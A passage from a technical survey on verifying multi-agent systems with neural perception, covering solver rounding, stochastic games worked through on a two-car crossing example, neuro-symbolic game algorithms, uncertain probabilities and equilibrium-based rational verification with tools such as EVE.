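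A negative result is still reliable, but after a positive one, a uniform strategy has to be found. Lomuscio and Raimondi try every uniform strategy, which works when the agent has finitely many local states, but an aircraft with a real-valued climb rate has infinitely many. The encoding doesn't work for uniform strategies either, because it treats a goal at step k as k separate one-step choices, whereas a uniform strategy must make the same choice in any two branches that look the same to the agent.

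A simple alternative is to propose a rule that the pilot can follow, such as "always use the stronger acceleration", and build it into the protocol. The ownship then has no choices left, a counterexample is a single path, and the program's size grows only linearly with the horizon. If the check succeeds, the pilot has a strategy they can actually carry out. If it fails, another rule may still work.

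The limit of two accelerations also affects the two sides differently. Giving the ownship fewer options than a real pilot has can only make its task harder, so a positive verdict still holds for a pilot with more. But limiting the intruder makes the ownship's task easier, so the proof does not cover an intruder that uses an acceleration between the two. Such an acceleration might lead to a different advisory one second later.

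### How precise is the proof?

The theorem that the encoding is correct assumes exact real numbers. But VenMAS uses double-precision numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001.

Because of the tolerance, the solver can accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. For example, it might accept a separation of 100.0000005 feet as a violation of "more than 100". Small errors can also have large effects, because the advisory with the highest score is the one chosen. If "climb" and "descend" are almost tied, an error of a millionth can swap their order, and the aircraft then follows a different path. The result is a false alarm, and exposing it requires running the whole tree of replies, which has up to 32 paths for five steps.

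Rounding inside the solver is more worrying because it can make the solver discard a real solution and report that none exists. The tool then marks a false property as proved, and there is no counterexample to run to check the result.

A solver also can't handle strict inequalities, so it accepts "at most 100" but not "less than 100". The companion study therefore allows only strict inequalities in its specifications, because the solver receives their negations, which are not strict. "More than 100 feet apart" fits this rule. At the crossing, "c ≤ 0" does not, since its negation is c > 0. That negation must be written as c ≥ 1, which is equivalent because c is a whole number.

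A safety margin partly protects against rounding errors. If the tool proves a separation of 101 feet, small errors in the altitude no longer matter, but rounding could still change which advisory is chosen when two are nearly tied. The aircraft's computer also rounds, possibly differently from the solver, so even a proof in exact arithmetic would need some margin before it applied to the real aircraft.

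### Work since 2020

Three years later, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros still named scalability as the main challenge and listed systems with any number of neural agents as future work. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) reduced that problem to verifying neural interpreted systems with a bounded number of agents. The 2025 method of Hosseini and colleagues added recurrent memory, but its specifications have no coalition operators. Other researchers have used the two-aircraft example to study equilibria.

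Network verifiers have become much faster since 2020, which helps with each transition but doesn't change the shape of the tree.

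## What changes when outcomes depend on chance?

With deterministic strategies, car A cannot guarantee a safe crossing, and car B cannot guarantee that it stops A. If the cars may choose at random, it is more useful to ask what probability of a safe crossing A can guarantee at best. Chance can also come from outside the cars, for instance when wheels slip on ice.

### Stochastic games and their value

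In a *concurrent stochastic game*, the players still choose simultaneously, but a joint action leads to a probability distribution over next states. Suppose each car's wheels slip one time in ten when it tries to move off. If A goes and B waits, the next state is "A across" with probability 0.9 and "both waiting" with probability 0.1.

A *randomised strategy* gives each available action a probability, which may depend on the history so far. Once every player has a strategy, every event in the game has a definite probability.

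A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here A tries to maximise the probability that it gets across, and B tries to minimise it. If A must announce its strategy first, B can pick the most damaging reply, although it can't foresee A's random draws. The highest probability that A can then guarantee is the *lower value*. If B must announce first, the lowest probability it can hold A to is the *upper value*. When the two are equal, that number is the *value* of the game.

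With deterministic strategies and at least two steps to play, the lower value of the crossing is 0 and the upper value is 1. The two values are equal if strategies can be randomised.

### The crossing with k steps left

Suppose the road is dry and A has k steps to get across. Let v be the value with k − 1 steps left. If k is at least 2, A's chances are:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 1 |
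| A waits | 1 | v |

If A waits and B goes, A's chance is 1 because the way is clear and A can go at the next step. With only one step left, A can't wait and go later, so both entries in the bottom row are 0. B then goes, and the value is 0.

For larger k, let A go with probability g. A's chance is 1 − g if B goes, and g + (1 − g)v if B waits. Increasing g lowers the first number and raises the second, so A does best when they are equal:

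1 − g = g + (1 − g)v, which gives g = (1 − v)/(2 − v).

The value is then 1 − g = 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0, this gives:

| Steps left | Value | A goes with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| k | 1 − 1/k | 1/k |

If A goes with probability 1/k when k steps are left, this is the same as A secretly picking one of the k steps at random, each equally likely, and going then. If B goes earlier, A crosses after it, and if B goes later, A has already crossed. The cars collide only if B goes at the step A picked, which happens with probability at most 1/k.

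On ice, where wheels slip one time in ten, the value with one step left rises from 0 to 0.09, because A now gets across if its own wheels grip and B's slip.

Without a time limit, A can spread its choice over as many steps as it likes, so the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. If A never goes first, B can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first step at which A might go, and if B waits until then and goes too, they collide with positive probability. A can get as close to 1 as it wants by going with a small enough probability at every step. If that probability is 0.01, A crosses with probability at least 0.99, but it may wait 100 steps on average.

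A probabilistic version of ATL can express this difference. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a coalition operator also has a probability threshold, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.99 ◇(p ≥ 1) means "A has a strategy that gets it across with probability at least 0.99, whatever B does". With randomised strategies and no time limit, this formula is true for every threshold below 1 but false for 1. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) notes more generally that games without a time limit may have no exact equilibrium. For the usual objectives and any ε above 0, they do have strategies from which no player could gain more than ε by deviating.

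The calculation for the crossing is an example of *value iteration*, which finds the value for k steps from the value for k − 1 steps by solving a small *matrix game* in each state. With more than two actions, a linear program solves the matrix game. It chooses v and the probabilities of A's actions to make v as large as possible, while keeping A's expected result against each of B's actions at least v. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, implemented this approach for finite games in the model checker PRISM-games.

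### Adding neural perception

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend value iteration to models with real-valued positions and neural perception. A *neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game* resembles the neural interpreted systems of Akintunde and colleagues, except that "local state" now means only the agent's private state, without the percept. There are two agents, each of which can stand for a whole coalition. The main differences are:

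- Each agent has only finitely many local states and percepts, and its network is a classifier that picks one of the percepts.
- After a joint action, each agent's next local state is random.
- There is no fixed horizon.

The environment changes deterministically, but the results also hold if it picks at random among finitely many next states.

Yan and colleagues give an example in which two vehicles move in a square with sides of 4 units and two parking spots. At each step, a vehicle moves half a unit up, down, left or right, or parks if it perceives that it has reached a spot. The classifier assigns each position to one of 16 grid cells. The red vehicle heads for one of the spots. If it perceives that the blue vehicle is closer to that spot and both are approaching it, red picks its target again at random, with probability 0.5 for each spot.

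Red tries to park without a crash, and blue tries to prevent this. They measure red's success by a *discounted reward*,

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* β is between 0 and 1. At each step, red receives 1,000 if it is at its spot without a crash, 500 if it is there with a crash, −1,000 if it crashes elsewhere, and 0 otherwise. β is 0.6.

### Turning a continuous space into regions

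The classifier has finitely many outputs, so it divides the continuous space into finitely many regions. The set of inputs that produce a given percept is that percept's *pre-image*. A ReLU network is linear once we fix which neurons are active, so for each combination of active neurons, "class 3 has the highest score" is a list of linear inequalities, with a fixed rule for ties. The solutions of these inequalities form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, so each pre-image is a finite union of polytopes.

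For a one-dimensional example, suppose car B's distance network produces the percept "near" if A is at most 4 metres from the middle of the crossing, and "far" otherwise. The pre-image of "near" is the range from −4 to 4 metres, and the pre-image of "far" is everything outside it.

These regions are too coarse to predict the next percept. Suppose A drives forward 2 metres per step. It will be near after the next step if its position is now between −6 and 2. Combining the two sets of boundaries gives five regions:

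| A's position | Percept now | Percept after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Below −6 | Far | Far |
| −6 to −4 | Far | Near |
| −4 to 2 | Near | Near |
| 2 to 4 | Near | Far |
| Above 4 | Far | Far |

The algorithm repeats this refinement as it computes the values:

1. Divide the states into regions such that all states in a region have the same local states, percepts and rewards. Set the value to 0 everywhere.
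2. Split each region until, for every joint action, all of its states move into the same regions of the previous partition with the same probabilities.
3. Pick one state in each region and solve its matrix game. Each entry is the immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the next state.
4. Give the result to the whole region, and repeat from step 2 until the values hardly change.

One state per region is enough because all the others have the same matrix.

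The method needs three conditions. The classifier and the rewards must be constant on each of finitely many regions. Every finite partition of the environment's states must have a finite partition of the states one step earlier that fits it, as in step 2. The environment's transition function must be measurable, a technical condition that makes the probabilities well defined. Yan and colleagues prove that the value then exists and that the algorithm converges to it. The discount factor ensures convergence, because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β.

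### The parking results

A Python prototype solved the parking game in 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. For each of red's two possible targets, the initial partition had one region for each pair of cells, or 16 × 16 = 256 regions. The final partition divided each vehicle's square into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 4,096 regions per target.

The algorithm stops when successive values differ by less than a chosen ε, here 0.000001. Yan and colleagues warn that this rule does not guarantee a result within ε of the true value. In this case, the discount factor guarantees that it is. No value can exceed 1,000/(1 − 0.6) = 2,500 in size, so after 46 rounds the error is at most 2,500 × 0.6⁴⁶, or less than 0.0000002, apart from rounding.

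However, the reported solution uses a linear classifier, not a neural network, and the classifier's boundaries are the grid lines. This keeps the partition small, because shifting the lines by half a unit puts them midway between the old ones, and a second shift puts them back on the old ones. With steps of 0.3 units, the same procedure would produce a 40 × 40 grid for each vehicle and about 2.6 million regions per target. Yan and colleagues also trained a network with ten hidden neurons and computed its regions, but they don't report solving the game with it. The network's boundaries are slanted, so shifted copies would rarely line up, and the partition would probably grow much larger. Yan and colleagues also describe a second algorithm, policy iteration, which avoids solving matrix games, but the parking example uses only value iteration.

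The example counts the vehicles as having crashed if the *classifier* puts them in the same cell. A network that put a vehicle in the wrong cell would therefore also change what counts as a crash, and the value could look good while real vehicles collided. The method doesn't require this definition, because rewards can depend on regions of actual positions.

### What discounting does to safety

A discounted reward depends on when an outcome occurs, so it differs from a probability of success. With β = 0.6, a crash after ten steps counts for 0.6% of an immediate one. In part of the square, red cannot avoid a crash before it reaches its spot, and the computed strategy has red move away because a later crash carries a smaller penalty.

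The crossing shows that the effect can be large. Suppose A gets a reward of 1 if it crosses at the first step, β at the second, β² at the third and so on, and 0 if it crashes. With no deadline, the matrix is:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 1 |
| A waits | β | βv |

For β = 0.6, the value is about 0.45, and A's best strategy is to go with probability 0.25 at every step. If B goes immediately, the chance of a collision is 25%. Without discounting, A could make this risk arbitrarily small by waiting longer. Even for β = 0.99, the risk is about 9%. A penalty for collisions would reduce the risk, but someone would have to decide how many steps of delay are as bad as one collision. For a safety requirement, it seems better to compute the probability of a collision directly, as PRISM-games can for finite models.

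### What the players are assumed to see

In the parking game, a strategy may depend on the exact positions of both vehicles. The classifier affects which actions are available, how red's target changes and what the rewards are, but it does not limit what the players know. The game's value can therefore be higher than what red could guarantee from its percepts alone against the same opponent. As with the coalition check for two aircraft, a negative result also holds for an agent with limited sight, but a positive result may not.

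In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) relax this assumption for one player. The first agent sees only its own local state and percept, and remembers what it has seen and done, while its opponent sees everything. Giving the opponent full information is a reasonable worst-case way to model an attacker, or a pedestrian whose intentions a car has to guess.

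A single level of belief is enough when only one agent has a limited view, because its fully informed opponent can work out exactly what it believes. If both agents had limited views, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, beliefs about those, and so on without end.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states. Yan and colleagues represent it as a finite list of weighted states, called *particles*. Suppose car B believes that A is at −7 or −5 metres, with equal probability. A then either stays or drives forward 2 metres, again with equal probability. Before B looks, the probabilities are 1/4 for −7, 1/2 for −5 and 1/4 for −3. If the percept is "far", B rules out −3, and the probabilities become 1/3 for −7 and 2/3 for −5. If the percept is "near", B knows that A is at −3. The update depends on A's strategy, so the algorithm has to solve for the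 strategies and the beliefs together.

It does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief:

1. Start from the initial belief. Solve the one-step matrix game there under both bounds, and use the results to tighten them.
2. Find the action and percept that lead to the largest remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by probability, and move to the belief that follows.
3. Continue until the gap is small enough for that depth. Then tighten the bounds again on the way back.
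4. Repeat until the gap at the initial belief is at most ε.

The bounds are valid at every stage, so stopping the algorithm early still gives a guarantee. Yan and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually terminates. They assume that the game has a value, which is not certain for games of this kind with a continuous state space.

### A pursuer with poor eyesight

In the first test, a pursuer chases an evader in a square with sides of 3 units. The pursuer uses a network with 14 hidden neurons to estimate which of nine cells it is in, but the network gives no information about where the evader is. The evader sees everything. The pursuer earns 100 at each step when both are actually in the same cell, so here a perception error cannot make a failure count as a success.

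Yan and colleagues trained a fairly precise network, whose pre-images consist of 48 polytopes, and a coarser one with 50. The limit was 120 minutes. Starting from a belief with a single particle, they obtained these bounds:

| Pursuers | Network | β | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precise | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| 1 | Precise | 0.8 | 9.88 | 16.29 | 120 |
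| 1 | Precise | 0.9 | 22.39 | 58.91 | 120 |
| 1 | Coarse | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |
| 2 | Precise | 0.7 | 14.13 | 39.94 | 120 |

Only the game with the coarse network converged within the time limit, because the pursuer could reach fewer regions. More time tightens the bounds only slowly. In the first row, they were already 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes.

In a simulation with the coarse network, the pursuer starts in the central cell but perceives itself to be in a corner. The perceived cell also determines which moves the pursuer may make, so it never visits some parts of the square, and the evader hides there. The table supports this, although the discount factors differ. Multiplying a value by 1 − β turns it into an average reward per step, weighted towards the early steps. This average is at most 0.36 with the coarse network, and at least 2.2 with the precise one at β = 0.9.

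### A car that guesses whether a pedestrian will cross

The second test uses a network trained on real traffic data. It predicts from a pedestrian's last two positions whether the person is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car sees this prediction and its own speed, and chooses to accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The pedestrian sees everything and may step out or turn back at any time.

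In many cases, the computed strategies avoided a crash in simulations where the pedestrian kept crossing. In others, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention late, and from one starting point Yan and colleagues could not find a strategy that was always safe.

The algorithm proved much less than the simulations suggest. Yan and colleagues describe the reward as −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Their reported bounds fit the same scale shifted up by 200, with 0 for a crash and 200 for any other step, which doesn't change the best strategy. With β = 0.7, never crashing is then worth 200/0.3 = 666.67. After two hours, the lower bound was 620.54, which is 46 less. A guaranteed crash after five steps would lower the value by only 200 × 0.7⁵, or about 34, so the bound does not exclude one. When the initial belief had two particles, the lower bound was 526.34, which doesn't even exclude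 a guaranteed crash after one step. Showing that these strategies are safe would require a tighter lower bound or a direct bound on the probability of a crash.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far, the model has contained exact probabilities, but in practice people estimate them from data. If wheels slipped in 10 of 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true slip rate runs from about 5% to 18%.

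He and Parker let each transition probability lie anywhere in an interval. They add *nature*, a player that picks the worst probabilities within the intervals, and compute what one player can guarantee against both nature and the opponent. On the icy crossing with one step left, nature would make A's wheels slip 18% of the time and B's only 5%, which lowers the value from 0.09 to 0.82 × 0.05 = 0.041. This guarantee is only as reliable as the intervals, and a 95% interval misses the true rate one time in twenty.

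The method turns the interval game into an ordinary stochastic game and is implemented in PRISM-games. Its reported running times for zero-sum games are comparable to those for games with exact probabilities. Every possible transition must have a lower probability limit above 0, so an interval from 0% to 18% for slipping would not be allowed.

Intervals treat the probabilities as unrelated, which can be too pessimistic. Berthon and colleagues give an example in which two companies share a river. Each either treats its wastewater or discharges it, and the water quality is low, normal or high. If one company treats its wastewater and the other does not, normal water becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high water stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is an unknown number between 0 and 0.25. Starting from normal, a company that always treats its wastewater can therefore count on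 high quality after two steps with probability at least

(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x),

which is never below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the worst case would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Berthon and colleagues study how hard it is to check such guarantees when agents have limited sight and limited memory. They represent memory by a finite automaton, which can do more than recall the last few observations. For example, it can remember indefinitely whether a light was red or blue. Their results are:

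| What is uncertain | Does every strategy reach a goal with the required probability? | Does a coalition formula hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, by up to ε | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP and coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Any number of shared parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ᴿ |

Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems whose guessed solutions an algorithm could check in polynomial time if it had a fast subroutine for NP-complete problems. ∀ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a formula about polynomials is true for all real numbers. Σ₃ᴿ is harder still, because its formulas start with "there are", then "for all", then "there are" again. All the entries are upper limits, and Berthon and colleagues leave open whether the coalition problems are that hard.

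The two Σ₂ᵖ results cover only deterministic strategies for the coalition. At the crossing, a deterministic strategy guarantees A nothing, so A needs a randomised one, and only the Σ₃ᴿ result applies to it. The models also have finitely many states and no neural networks.

The order of the quantifiers matters here as well. Berthon and colleagues set out to find strategies that work despite the uncertainty, but their formal definition requires only that the formula be true for each possible set of probabilities. Read literally, this allows a different strategy for each set. Suppose ice has blocked one of two roads, and the driver doesn't know which. Whichever road is blocked, the other is open, so the formula is true, but no single choice works in both cases. The definition by He and Parker avoids this problem because the player has to choose a strategy before nature chooses the probabilities.

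## What can be verified when each agent pursues its own goal?

In a zero-sum game, car B's only goal is to stop car A, but most drivers want to get across too. If we know an agent's goal, we can leave out behaviour that would defeat that goal. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this is typically less conservative than preparing for a hostile opponent.

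Most of this work uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### The crossing with payoffs

Suppose the cars choose only once, at the same moment, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

"A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium because A's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it waited, and B's would drop from 1 to −10 if it went. "B goes, A waits" is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both go, either car would do better by waiting, and if both wait, either would do better by going.

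The cars can also choose at random in equilibrium. If B goes with probability g, A's expected payoff is −10g + 2(1 − g) = 2 − 12g from going and g from waiting. Randomising is optimal for A only if these are equal, which gives g = 2/13. By symmetry, A also goes with probability 2/13. The cars then collide with probability 4/169, or about 2.4%, and both wait about 72% of the time. Each car's expected payoff is only 2/13.

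The requirement "no collision" therefore holds in the two deterministic equilibria but not in the randomised one. A harsher penalty makes a collision less likely but does not rule it out. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, the probability falls to about 1 in 250,000, but both cars then wait 99.6% of the time.

A traffic light does much better. Suppose it picks one car by a fair coin toss and shows "go" to that car and "wait" to the other. If the other car obeys, a car that sees "go" gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, and a car that sees "wait" gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. The cars never collide, and each gets 1.5 on average, nearly ten times as much as in the randomised equilibrium. Nobody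 has to enforce the signal, but the proof assumes that the light never shows "go" to both cars.

### Three questions about equilibria

*Rational verification* asks which temporal properties hold when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. In the basic version, each agent's goal is a formula of linear temporal logic. The agent prefers every path that satisfies its goal to every path that doesn't, and has no other preferences. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, study three questions:

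- **Non-Emptiness:** does a Nash equilibrium exist?
- **E-Nash:** does the property hold in at least one equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does it hold in every equilibrium?

E-Nash suits a designer who can assign each agent a strategy, while A-Nash suits someone who knows the agents' goals but not which strategies they will choose.

In the crossing where cars can try again at every step, suppose each car's goal is to get across. With deterministic strategies, waiting forever is not an equilibrium, because A could go while B waits. A collision is not one either, because A could have waited at that step, let B across and then gone. If only one car ever crosses, the other could have gone when the road was clear, so that is not an equilibrium either. Both cars therefore cross safely in every deterministic equilibrium, although neither could guarantee this against a hostile opponent.

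The answer changes if each car wants to be across *first*, so that A's goal is (q ≤ 0) U (p ≥ 1). It is then an equilibrium for both cars to go immediately and crash. If B goes immediately, A cannot be first, so A fails whether it waits or crashes. A yes-or-no goal makes A indifferent between the two. Adding "and never collide" to A's goal would not help, because A would still fail either way. Numerical payoffs can express that a crash is worse than coming second.

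A-Nash can also be true because no equilibrium exists. Suppose car A's goal is to get across, car B's goal is to stop it, and neither has a deterministic strategy that guarantees success. On every path exactly one car fails, and that car could have succeeded by choosing a different strategy. There is then no deterministic equilibrium, so every property holds in "every equilibrium", including "the cars collide". This is why it is worth checking Non-Emptiness first.

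### How EVE searches for an equilibrium

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called EVE, short for Equilibrium Verification Environment. It relies on a simple observation. An agent that meets its goal has no reason to deviate, and an agent that fails has none either if the others can still stop it after any deviation. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Translate each goal into an automaton that records progress towards it, and combine these automata with the game.
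2. Choose which agents meet their goals (the winners). The others are the losers.
3. For each loser, compute the states in which all the other agents together can prevent it from meeting its goal. These states form its *punishment region*.
4. Delete every state that lies outside some loser's punishment region. Also delete every joint action from which a loser could leave its region by changing only its own action.
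5. Search what remains for a path that meets every winner's goal. For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy the property.
6. If there is no such path, go back to step 2 and try another set of winners.

If step 5 finds a path, the equilibrium strategies are to follow it and punish any loser that leaves it. EVE answers A-Nash by searching for a counterexample, an equilibrium that violates the property.

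Each punishment region in step 3 is the solution of a zero-sum game between one loser and the coalition of all other agents. EVE solves this game as a parity game in which the coalition moves first, as ATL∗AS does. Assuming that agents pursue their own goals therefore still requires the worst-case analysis of coalitions, because the algorithm repeats that analysis for every possible loser.

When each car wants to be first, "both waiting" is in both punishment regions, since either car can stop the other from being first by going. The algorithm then finds:

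| Winners | Joint actions left at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All four | No path, because only one car can be first |
| A | Those in which A goes | Equilibrium, A crosses first |
| B | Those in which B goes | Equilibrium, B crosses first |
| Neither | Both go | Equilibrium, the cars collide |

So E-Nash is true for "no collision" and A-Nash is false.

EVE handles only deterministic strategies. A check with the same restriction would report that every equilibrium of the one-shot crossing with payoffs is safe, because it would miss the randomized equilibrium, which has a 2.4% chance of a crash.

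### How hard is rational verification?

When the goals are written in linear temporal logic, all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, as is checking ATL∗. EVE's running time is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. The number of agents matters partly because *n* agents have 2ⁿ possible sets of winners.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, show that simpler goals make the problem much easier. One option is *GR(1)*, a fragment of linear temporal logic whose formulas have the form

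(□◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψₘ) → (□◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₙ).

In words, if every ψ holds infinitely often, then every φ does too. Each ψ and φ describes a single state. The requirement for the crossing can be written in this form, as □◇(c ≤ 0) ∧ □◇(p + q ≥ 2), because collisions and successful crossings are both permanent.

Another option is a *mean-payoff* goal, where each agent maximises its long-run average reward per step. For E-Nash, the results are:

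| Agents' goals | Property | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Linear temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean-payoff | Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean-payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

Ordinary model checking for linear temporal logic, which involves no equilibrium, is also PSPACE-complete. Assuming that agents act rationally therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class when their goals are GR(1) or mean-payoff. The lower complexity comes mainly from the punishment regions, which take only polynomial time to compute for GR(1) goals.

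Learned agents often fall outside these cases. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted reward, and nobody knows whether rational verification is decidable for games with discounted rewards. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, proves that it is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is roughly to decide whether some infinite sequence of rewards adds up to exactly a given discounted total. Whether that problem is decidable has long been an open question. Brice also gives a procedure that eventually confirms every true claim but may run forever on a false one. If each agent must instead keep a resource such as fuel from running out, rational verification is undecidable.

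When agents may randomise and maximise their expected payoff, no algorithm can always decide whether a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. The problem is easier for one-shot games and when every agent is extremely averse to risk, a case that Brice proves is NP-complete. When agents have limited sight, as with coalitions, the problem is again undecidable, and with more than two agents this holds even for deciding whether any equilibrium exists.

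### EVE's running times

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two older tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. In a *gossip protocol*, servers switch between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each wants to exchange updates again and again. In a *replica control protocol*, agents queue for access to a data item and the others vote on each request. The times below are in seconds, and the time limit was 7,200.

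| Protocol | Agents | States | Existence, EVE | Existence, PRALINE | A-Nash, EVE | A-Nash, PRALINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 549 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 17 | 255 | 336 | Timeout |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 4,697 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| Replica control | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 67 |
| Replica control | 6 | 7 | 5.9 | 94 | 16 | Timeout |
| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 167 | Timeout | 747 | Timeout |

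MCMAS was faster than EVE with two or three agents, but took 761 seconds to check whether the four-agent gossip protocol has an equilibrium. The A-Nash comparison somewhat favours EVE, because the other tools do not support A-Nash directly and had to solve a game with two extra players.

EVE outperforms the other tools, but the models tested are tiny. A model with eight agents and nine states took almost three minutes, because the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gutierrez and colleagues report that translating the goals and the model into a parity game takes most of the running time, while solving the game is comparatively quick.

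The protocols are a better test of speed than of the equilibrium assumption. For the gossip protocol, EVE confirmed that no equilibrium has all the servers exchanging updates forever, and that in every equilibrium some server keeps returning to its clients. But the rules send any servers that exchange updates together back to their clients at the next step, so both results hold on every path, whether or not it results from an equilibrium, and an ordinary model checker could have established them.

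A third test resembles the crossing. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with random obstacles and must move at every step. Each has the goal of reaching the other's starting corner. EVE searched for an equilibrium in which they never occupy the same cell. On 7 × 7 grids, with 228 states on average, the search took 49 seconds. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist, for example when one robot has no spare cells to move back and forth in while the other passes.

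As Gutierrez and colleagues describe the grid, however, a crash does not stop a robot, and neither robot's goal mentions crashes. Neither robot can keep the other from its corner, so neither can threaten or punish the other. When both corners are reachable, the question is just whether some path gets both robots there without a crash. Checking whether *every* equilibrium is safe would have been a harder test, which Gutierrez and colleagues do not report.

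Another experiment shows that whether an equilibrium exists can depend on what the agents can observe. In a game with three players, EVE found an equilibrium, but PRALINE and MCMAS reported none. Strategies in EVE can react to the other players' actions, while strategies in PRALINE and MCMAS react only to the resulting states. If two agents could have caused the same change of state, the others may not know whom to punish. A network that observes its neighbours' positions but not their control inputs may have the same problem, so an equilibrium found by EVE could rely on information that the network lacks.

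### One fixed policy among agents with goals

A company may know its own car's policy but only the goals of the cars around it. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) fix the strategy of one player, the *Leader* (here, the company's car), and ask whether the Leader's specification holds for every rational response by the others. They build the fixed strategy into the game, so that the Leader has no choices left, and then check all equilibria of the new game. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) also considers responses that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no component of the environment could do better without another doing worse.

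Suppose A's policy is fixed and B wants to get across. If A runs G, which goes immediately, B can succeed only by going after A. If A runs W, which gives way, B can succeed only by going at some point, and A then follows. Both policies therefore meet the full requirement against a rational partner.

These proofs assume that B responds to the policy that A actually runs. Suppose two companies each verify G in this way and put it on the road. Both proofs are valid, but the cars collide because each company had fixed its own policy and assumed that the other car would adapt.

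### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would hurt the agent making it. In a version of the one-shot crossing with the same payoffs, A chooses first and B sees the choice. If B's strategy is to go whatever A does, A's best response is to wait, which gives A 1 instead of −10 and gives B 2. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did go, B would wait, because a payoff of 1 is better than a crash.

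A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur when the agents follow those strategies. Here B must wait if A goes and go if A waits, so A goes. If A is an ambulance and the system is required to let it cross first, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium meets this requirement, but not every Nash equilibrium does.

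Brice and colleagues consider subgame-perfect equilibria better suited than Nash equilibria to games played over time. This stricter definition does not always make verification harder. In games where agents take turns, checking a fixed strategy against rational responses is coNP-complete for parity goals under both definitions. If each agent wants to reach a target as fast as possible, the problem is coNP-complete for Nash equilibria but PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria.

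Subgame-perfect equilibria may not exist, though, even in games that have Nash equilibria. Suppose A and B take turns and care about their average reward:

- If A stops the game at its turn, both earn 1 per step from then on.
- If B stops it, both earn 2 per step.
- While neither stops, A earns 0 and B earns 3.

No deterministic plan is stable after every history. If, from some point on, A never plans to stop, B won't stop either, and A would gain by stopping. If A instead plans to stop at infinitely many of its turns, B will stop before A's next planned stop, to get 2 instead of 1. A would then gain at every planned stop by letting the game continue until B stops.

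If the game also has a bystander who always receives 0, the claim "the bystander gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium" is vacuously true, because the game has no such equilibria. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos", since a strategy can pass the check by leaving the other agents with no rational response. The remedy is to check the responses that are *as rational as possible*. In this game, there are strategies under which no agent can gain more than 1 by deviating after any history, and no strategies achieve a smaller bound. When the claim is checked against those strategies, it is false, as it should be.

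Some threats that a person would abandon are credible when a machine makes them. If B runs a fixed policy of going whatever A does, B will go even when that means crashing into A. Subgame perfection is a reasonable assumption for an agent that reconsiders at every step, but less reasonable for a network that has never learned what to do in that situation.

### Groups that deviate together

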